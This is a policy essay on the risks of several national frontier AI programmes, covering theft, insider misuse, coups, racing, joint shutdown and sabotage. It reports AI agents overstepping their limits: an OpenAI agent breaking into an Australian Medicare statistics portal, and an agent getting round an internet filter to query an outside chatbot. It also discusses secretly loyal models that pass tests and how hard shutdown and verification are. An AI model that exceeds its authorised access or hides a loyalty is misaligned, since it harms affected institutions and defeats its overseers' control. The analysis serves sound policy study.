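Governments check their suppliers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude also received the highest U.S. certification for cloud services that handle unclassified government information. But these approvals are mainly about keeping the government's secrets safe, and they don't show that the model's weights are safe from a foreign state.

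### One large target or several smaller ones

Suppose the United States gave Britain, France, Japan and two other allies copies of the same model. A thief would need only one copy, so the model would be no safer than its least secure site. If four of the allies' sites each had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year and the fifth had a 10% chance (these numbers are invented), the chance that at least one site lost them that year would be about 13.5%. Halving the risk at the four safer sites would reduce this only to 11.8%, while cutting the fifth site's risk to 1% would reduce it to 4.9%.

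People have already leaked less valuable models in this way. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A year later, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Both developers had trusted outsiders with a copy, as an American developer would have to trust an allied government.

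The danger is smaller if each country trains its own model. A thief who breaks into the Japanese programme then gets only the Japanese model, which may be some months behind the frontier. But that model may still be good enough to attack a hospital's computers.

Keeping all the weights in one place could attract stronger attacks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western AI project with several, and much of its reasoning also applies to national programmes. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for security and better access to government expertise. It would also be a more attractive target, so hostile states might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought thinks the weights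 would be harder to steal from a single project, but is unsure whether this would outweigh the stronger attacks.

In the example, five equally good sites have a combined yearly risk of 4.9%, so moving everything to one of them would make theft more likely only if stronger attacks raised that site's risk about fivefold. Such a rise seems more plausible for attacks by China than by criminals. Forethought also expects centralisation to do more to keep weights from weaker attackers than from China, which has the skill to break in and would have a stronger motive.

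A thief can steal know-how as well as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. Someone can reveal part of this knowledge in a brief conversation or by leaving it on a visible screen. A government can lock the weights in one building, but the know-how is in code, documents and people's heads. Leicht's proposed coalition alone would need about 3,000 technical staff. More national programmes would therefore spread this knowledge even if none lost its weights.

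### Insiders with a valid login

In 2013, the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases to an American senator in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems since 2003. Several had spied on partners or former partners. One man, on his first day with access, looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. Some cases came to light only because the person confessed, so there were probably others that nobody found. Someone like this could have a frontier AI system break into a former girlfriend's phone and summarise years of her messages.

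The risk of misuse by insiders may depend more on how many people have access than on how many governments have their own system. Suppose one user in 10,000 seriously misuses the system each year. If five governments each give 1,000 officers access to a national system, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 39%. The chance is the same if all 5,000 officers use one American system.

Separate national systems do change who can detect unauthorised use. If a British officer uses an American company's service, the company can see his requests and has little reason to protect him. If Britain runs its own copy, the agency that employs him may be the only one that can read the logs, and it might prefer to deal with the matter quietly. But a national system appeals to many governments largely because it keeps foreign companies from seeing what their intelligence officers are working on.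 A better solution than relying on a foreign company is to give the logs to an independent inspector at home. Britain already has a commissioner, a senior judge, who reviews how its intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers.

More programmes would also need more engineers and administrators. These staff can do more damage than ordinary users because they may be able to copy the weights or switch off the logs. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding had copied material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A programme can require two people to approve each sensitive step, but a small country may struggle to find and vet enough experts for that.

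### Leaders who break the law

Logs and inspectors offer much less protection if the person misusing the system runs the government. So far, leaders who wanted to seize or keep power illegally have needed many people to cooperate. During the Algiers coup of 1961, many French conscripts heard de Gaulle's appeal on their transistor radios and refused to follow the rebel generals, who soon gave up.

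Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, so that it passed every test and later turned the army's robots against the government. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to take over. *AI-enabled coups* describes such takeovers as possible even in established democracies.

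A takeover might also be gradual. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) covers the possibility that an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances, or that a private group builds its own AI-controlled armed force.

The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, so it does not show that today's models could replace an army. Seizing power gradually takes less capable AI. A government that wanted to monitor journalists, or search judges' pasts for a reason to dismiss them, could already get a lot of help from a current model.

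Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. More national programmes would give governments more providers to choose from only if they used each other's models. If the British government ran its army, police and tax office on one national model, it would have fewer independent suppliers than before. If five countries did the same, each could end up with a single supplier under its own president or prime minister.

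Secret loyalties raise a similar problem. Forethought thinks they would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose them. With several national programmes, other countries would have skilled outsiders, but they could find a secret loyalty only if a government let them examine its model. It would probably refuse if the model helped to run its armed forces.

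Having several national programmes makes a coup somewhere more likely, but makes it harder for the leaders of any one coup to dominate the world. If the only frontier systems were American, a coup in Washington could leave nobody able to resist the new rulers. If Britain, France and Japan had comparable systems, they could at least defend themselves.

Whether this trade is good for an ally depends partly on how stable its government is. A country with strong courts and a free press can reasonably worry more about Washington than about its own leaders. In a less stable country, people might be safer if a foreign supplier could cut off their government. Even rich democracies can't be sure which group they belong to. France, for example, faced an attempted coup by its own generals in 1961.

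### Who is the lawful authority?

It is not always clear who has lawful authority to approve a use. If a company owns a model and a government uses it, both may claim the right to decide what it may be used for. Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed this in 2026.

According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth labelled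 it a supply chain risk.

He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The best argument for his position is that an elected government answers to voters and courts, while the head of an AI company does not. One of his officials also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception, which could be disastrous during an attack.

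Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In its argument about reliability, Anthropic was like an aircraft maker that refuses to approve its plane for a dangerous manoeuvre. Its argument about surveillance was more political, because Anthropic was ruling out uses that Congress had not banned.

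In practice, Anthropic had very little control over how the Pentagon used Claude. It could not see the Pentagon's requests, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. A safeguard in the version for national security users gave requests a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The restrictions existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might never have found out.

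Two courts have ruled on the label, under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she also found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not disagree with Lin that the first law requires a hostile motive, but decided that the second requires only a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

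The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from work its contractors do for it, but does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

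The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. This was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, so the incident is weak evidence about the version for the armed forces. But the court was right that a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks. An ally that installed an American model on its own computers might be safe from later interference with that copy, but an American company would still have chosen what the model refuses to do.

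The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud companies may come to act almost as regulators, noting that Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Claude Fable 5. The article predicts that Washington will tighten its control in stages, first gaining access to information, then requiring permission for some releases, and finally integrating the labs closely with defence. It argues that the more the armed forces depend on frontier models, the more the government will insist on being able to override a company's objections. China's government already has more ways to compel its developers, so it has less need to take them over.

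A government that trained and owned its own model would avoid disputes with a supplier, and its own law would determine who could authorise use. But it would also lose a supplier that could refuse its requests. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon publicly, sue it and keep selling Claude to other customers. A government would probably dismiss a state laboratory director who tried this, and it would keep the model.

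### Systems that go beyond their orders

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies show that a system can exceed its authority without help from a thief or a rogue officer. National programmes could make this more dangerous because governments would want to connect their systems to police records, military networks and intelligence databases. An agent that gained administrator access to these could obtain anything a human thief might want, perhaps including its own weights.

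More controllers would also make it harder to work out who was responsible for an attack. If an AI agent on a British government server attacked a Polish power company, Poland would have to find out whether British ministers had ordered the attack, an officer had acted alone, a hacker had taken over the server or the agent had gone beyond its task. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even though it had the logs. A government without the logs might retaliate before it knew who was responsible.

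Making AI systems more obedient would reduce this risk but increase the danger from leaders who break the law. A perfectly obedient model would stay within its orders, but would also help with a coup if its commander ordered one. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful and might refuse a legitimate order in an emergency. The Pentagon cited a similar fear as its reason for excluding Claude.

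Limiting what a system can access avoids this conflict. A model with no connection to weapons cannot fire them by mistake or help a general use them against parliament. But each government would have to accept that limit on its own system, and those that want AI mainly for their armed forces would be the least willing.

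## Could several governments restrain or stop their AI systems together?

If a single government ran every frontier AI system, it could pause them all. If five governments each ran their own, all five would have to decide to pause, but any one of them could take a dangerous step alone. Two mathematical models that the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped develop show how this division of control can weaken restraint even if nobody wants a disaster.

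### When one government is enough

Suppose five governments each own a model that is very good at biology, and each is considering whether to publish its weights. Publication would speed up medical research, but it would also help people who want to make biological weapons, and nobody could undo it. Suppose also that the harm would outweigh the benefit. Each government wants what is best for the world and studies the question carefully, but any of them may get the answer wrong, and the harm would follow even if only one published.

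Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this as a bias towards action that grows with the number of parties. In their model, an act has a true value, each party's estimate is that value plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is positive. Let the true value be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A party then acts wrongly whenever its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If N parties make independent errors, the chance that at least one acts is

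1 − 0.84^N

This is 29% for two parties, 58% for five and 82% for ten.

The same arithmetic makes a joint pause harder to achieve. Suppose a pause has a value of +1, but only if all five governments stop. Each government recognises that the pause is worthwhile about 84% of the time, so all five agree only about 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

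Having several governments able to act helps when an act is good and needs only one of them. If a government finds a serious flaw in a widely used model, it can publish a warning without asking anyone. If the warning has a value of +1, at least one of five governments would almost certainly publish it, while a single government would have an 84% chance of doing so.

The 58% figure also assumes that the governments' errors are independent, but allies share intelligence and read the same test results. If half of the variance in each government's error came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of the five acted wrongly would fall to about 41%. If they shared all their errors, it would be 16%, the same as for one government.

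The governments in this example are also rather naive, because a government that finds itself alone in wanting to publish should suspect that it has made a mistake. Under some further assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four parties should act only if its estimate of the act's value is above 1. If the act is worth −1, this rule cuts the chance that at least one of them will act from about 50% to 9%. If it is worth +1, at least one will still act about 94% of the time. This supports *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, which argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects any group of agents. But a government can set its threshold well only if it knows roughly how many others face the same choice, which is hard to know when programmes are secret.

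A binding vote would do even better. In this model, a majority of five governments would approve the harmful act only about 3% of the time, so five governments that vote are safer than one that decides alone. But it is difficult to get governments to accept losing the vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a scheme to cool the planet, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the result. National laws don't solve the problem either, because the country with the most optimistic view of an act is the most likely to allow it.

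Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether more conformity would have made history go better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would probably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the concession as evidence that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial. This is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for acts like publishing dangerous model weights, where one irreversible mistake could outweigh many successes.

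Allied programmes would also join a field that already has many developers. Suppose that eleven developers in the United States and China could each take the harmful step. The chance that at least one does so is about 85%, and adding three allied governments would raise it to 91%. This increase is much smaller than the increase from one decider to four, but the calculation assumes that Washington and Beijing leave the decision to the developers.

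### Racing and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Unlike the actors in the first model, who all want what is best for the world, these teams want to win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

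A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they all choose

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. At this value of s, the gain and the loss balance. With more teams in the race, each expects to win less often, so it expects to bear less of the cost of its own shortcuts.

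The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 5, capability matters much more.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Hostility (e) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
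|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More hostility always increases the danger, and more teams usually do too. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is rarely weak.

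In this model, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team may be tempted to take more risks if it knows it is weak or sees a rival close behind. This does not make secrecy a good policy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder the trust that might help teams reduce hostility or agree to slow down. The model also leaves out what teams learn from each other's accidents.

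When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level in the model is its lead over the second team divided by e, the hostility between teams, so the third and fourth teams have no effect. A British programme a year behind the American leaders would do little to make them hurry if a Chinese developer was only six months behind. A coalition that caught up with the leaders would have a larger effect. But the model treats every pair of teams as equally hostile, and Washington would presumably mind a British success much less than a Chinese one.

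The assumption that precautions always slow a team down is also doubtful. OpenAI lost weeks of training in 2026 because its agents broke out of their tests. If accidents are frequent and seriously set back the developer, careful teams may win more often. The model assumes one race with one winner, so it fits poorly if several developers can stay near the frontier for years.

### The Medicare breach, step by step

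Both models are about decisions that governments can make without time pressure. In an emergency, someone has to detect the problem, identify the system responsible, notify the people affected, decide what to do, stop the system and verify that it has stopped.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal test. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved both public and non-public files from the website, a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent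 had reached patient records.

The intrusion went undetected for almost eight weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems missed it and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. By then the intrusion was easy to attribute, because OpenAI had the logs. If Australian staff had noticed it in June, they would have seen only an unknown attacker on a government health server.

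OpenAI took another four weeks to notify the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company told the government it had been "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and often found hoaxes in it. They saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

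OpenAI had a better channel for telling the Australian government about the breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government formally learned of it. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time, but his company did.

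This is weak evidence that having several controllers causes delay, since one company controlled the agent and was responsible for about twelve of the thirteen weeks. It is better evidence that the first three steps can fail even between friends, when the harm is small and nobody is trying to hide it. Marles's colleague Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers now exploit newly detected weaknesses within about 10 hours, compared with about two and a half years before AI. A warning that takes nine days to get through a government is nearly useless against attacks that fast.

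The Medicare case hardly tested the last three steps, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access. If the agent had still been active, the Australian government could have disconnected the portal, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to shut down the agent. Only OpenAI or the American government could have shut it down, and Australia would have had to rely on one of them to confirm that no other copies were doing the same thing.

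If five governments ran copies of a dangerous model, each would have to complete every step of the shutdown, and a joint stop would take as long as the slowest government took. Suppose each has an 80% chance of shutting down its system within a day of a warning. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five do so is about one in three. A government that relied on its system for air defence might also want to see the evidence first, or wait until others had stopped.

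Verification may be the hardest step, because each government would have to let outsiders see what its computers were doing. A satellite can show that a data centre is drawing power, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering ordinary requests. A government could also switch off its main data centre and run a hidden copy of the model elsewhere.

Australia has concentrated on notification and access. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Press reports described reporting of AI incidents as mandatory, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the text as saying only that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. In October a parliamentary committee had gone further, calling for independent experts inside the leading AI companies and,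 as a condition of training in Australia, early access to new models for security agencies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI has few reasons to object to a reporting rule and told the committee it would support one. The early-access condition gives Australia leverage only if companies want to train models there.

### The pauses of 2026

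Developers slowed down several times in 2026, mostly after losing control of their systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

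On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run. According to the Press Trust of India, it then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian committee that staff could now stop training if a model went onto the internet when it was not supposed to.

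These pauses show that a developer will accept some delay when it has clear evidence against its own model. They provide much less evidence about joint restraint, because each company decided for itself whether to pause, what to stop and when it was safe to restart. Competitors did not have to stop, and Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the result for a race in which every team knows the others' capability, where a leader with a small lead can take few safety precautions without risking that lead.

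On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

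The companies therefore agreed most readily on the measure that delays them the least. Evaluators inside a company could make later steps easier, because a competitor or a foreign government might believe them when they confirmed a pause. But an evaluator cannot make anyone else stop, and companies that agree to slow down may breach competition law.

A government could solve the problem inside its own country by requiring all its developers to slow down at once. President Trump has shown little interest in this. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

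### A hotline without a definition

The same president and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI at their Washington summit in September, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI".

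Neither text explains what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer at each end. The definition matters because each government will be tempted to exclude its own intelligence operations. The Medicare email also shows what can happen to a warning when no particular person is expecting it.

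The channel could be most useful in a case like the one the researcher Christopher LaRoche described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November. If American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure by mistake, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick call would help, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered an attack could make the same call.

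Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two countries compare ways of testing models before release (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

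VOA notes that this understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Even under Bessent's version, a violation would be hard to see, since an officer who approves a machine's proposal in 20 seconds still counts as human involvement. The two leaders may develop the understanding at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where officials expected them to meet again.

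Competition continued throughout. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

A dialogue between two governments can work because only two are at the frontier. If Britain, Japan and France had comparable systems, an American promise to Beijing would not bind them, and China might refuse to slow down while three American allies carried on. The five governments would also need ten separate channels for each to talk directly to every other. But the channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out Australia, where an American AI agent broke into a government website.

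### Sabotage instead of agreement

Some people expect rivals to restrain each other without an agreement. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that states would sabotage a rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They think a state would have reason to do this whether it expected the rival to control the AI or lose control of it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

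A state might start by spying on a rival's AI project and then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly use malicious software to attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. The rival knows this, so it does not try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want states to make the threat more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

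Sabotage makes sense for an attacker if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that it works, L is the loss it would prevent, and C is its cost, including retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.5 and C is 20. If sabotage ended a project that would have cost the attacker 100, the expected gain of 50 would justify it. If it only delayed the project by a few months, L might be 10 and the expected gain only 5.

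Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, both AI policy researchers, argued in 2025 that the threat of mutual sabotage probably would not work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state might not know that its rival was close to a decisive advantage until it was too late, or might attack a project that was nowhere near such an advantage. Sabotage would also do only temporary damage if the rival had copies of its model weights and spare computers elsewhere.

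Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also questioned the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so both sides are safe as long as neither attacks. MAIM depends on a willingness to attack first, while the other side is still building its AI system. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that nuclear deterrence also works with vague red lines and that the alternatives are worse. Their reply is reasonable on vagueness, but it does not remove the pressure to act early.

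The closer nuclear comparison is McNamara's fear that a small, vulnerable force would invite an attack. A national AI project that trains its models in one or two large data centres is much like a force of bombers on a few airfields. Britain and France solved this problem by putting missiles on submarines, but nobody can hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Once training is over, the owner can copy the weights to many places, so a rival has the most reason to strike before then.

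Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have been rare. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. American officials considered action against China's programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. A middle power's AI project would probably be an even less tempting target. If it stayed well behind the frontier, no great power would have much reason to risk a war over it. If it caught up, the United States would probably already have helped it or tried to stop it.

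If there were more programmes, governments would gain less from attacking any one of them, because the others would carry on. Each programme would be a little safer from sabotage, but sabotage could not restrain the field as a whole. Governments that expected their rivals to use sabotage might also mistake an accident like the one in Australia for the start of an attack.

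## Would one controller, or shared control, be safer than several?

Several separate AI programmes bring more chances of an accident and require more governments to agree before everything stops, which is an argument for a single controller. Davidson and Hadshar considered a version of this idea in their comparison of one Western project with several, published by Forethought in 2024. They asked whether the United States should merge its companies' efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can) into one project. They found it very unclear whether merging them would do good or harm, and guessed that it would probably do harm.

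They wrote about American companies because they expected no serious developers outside the United States and China. They thought that if allies had projects too, a merger would bring larger benefits, because a race is harder to regulate across borders. But it would also do more harm, by concentrating power more sharply, and would be less likely to happen.

### One Western project or several

A merger would end most racing between Western projects. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that this would help much, because regulation could also restrain several projects and competition has some good effects. Companies may look for faults in each other's systems, or publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. A commenter on their post replied that no such competition on safety had appeared in the past year, and that a company with a real solution would have to give trade secrets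 to its competitors.

Merging Western AI projects could make the race with China safer or more dangerous. A project that pooled all Western computing power might gain a large enough lead to pause at a dangerous point. But China might merge its own developers in response, and American politicians who had promoted the merger as a way to beat China would find a pause hard to defend. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by hostility, so a lead of 0.3 and a hostility of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If a merger raised the lead to 0.4 but the hostility to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5.

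One author expected that the American government could protect between two and five projects against routine attacks by the most capable states. A commenter disputed the claim that a merged project would attract more thieves, arguing that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief however many projects exist. The reply was that China would infer from the merger itself how much Washington valued the technology. That seems plausible for China, but it matters less for criminals, who want whatever they can sell or use.

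Davidson and Hadshar favoured several projects over one, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems, and closer ties to the American government. Its founders could set limits on it, such as a ban on political lobbying or a duty to let many companies sell access to its models. But a later government could drop those limits, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

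The most serious reply in the comments compares each project to a draw from an urn of safe and unsafe AI systems. Every extra project adds a draw, and one unsafe system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. One author answered that one safe system might save everyone, because a project that learned to make powerful AI safe could show the others how, or at least prove that it was possible.

Suppose that each project has a 40% chance of solving this problem, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and the chance that all five do is 1%. Five projects are therefore much safer than one if a single success protects the world, but much more dangerous if a single failure ruins it.

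Whether several projects are safer than one depends on whether safe AI systems can defend people against unsafe ones. The commenter thought that attackers have the advantage, citing engineered pandemics and the success of many assassins and terrorists. The author expected one project's success to matter more than one project's failure for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world. If it does, the best number of projects will fall as AI improves. That would be awkward, because governments find it much harder to close a programme than to start one. In a later exchange, apparently the same author wrote that two projects were probably better than one or six.

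A single project might also be easier to stop, as the authors agreed, because critics would have fewer people to persuade. If its researchers saw early signs that a model was deceiving them, they could study the problem for months without a Western competitor overtaking them. But this helps only if the people in charge want to stop. One commenter expected President Trump to give such a project to someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

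Others expected a government project to be slow, but disagreed about whether that was a drawback. One cited nuclear fusion, arguing that governments spent half a century funding ever larger versions of one reactor design while better designs may have gone undiscovered. Another blamed fusion's slow progress on a lack of the necessary materials and electronics. A slower project gives safety researchers more time, but bureaucracy would probably slow their work as well.

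Outsiders would also find it harder to catch a single controller's mistakes. Suppose its testers miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If two other developers also examined the model and each missed the flaw half the time, the chance that all three missed it would be 5%, provided they used different methods. In 2026, Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. A single controller could hire outside testers, but it would decide what they saw and whether to act on their findings. If it wrongly withdrew a model, its customers would have no other supplier.

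Davidson and Hadshar think that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one good version with several projects, every developer would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The commenter with the urn would call that centralisation, and it does centralise the most dangerous decision, but several organisations could still run models and check each other's work. An allied government that accepted this rule would keep its existing models and need permission to train a much more capable one.

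### Do the arguments for second nuclear centres carry over?

Supporters of the British and French nuclear forces say these forces insure against American withdrawal, would survive an attack on American weapons, cover regional targets and complicate an enemy's calculations. Some of these claims apply to AI better than others.

Of the arguments for independent nuclear forces, insurance applies best to AI, because a government with its own model, even a weaker one, could have kept working through the suspension of June 2026. The government would use the model every day, unlike a missile, so it would find out early whether the model worked.

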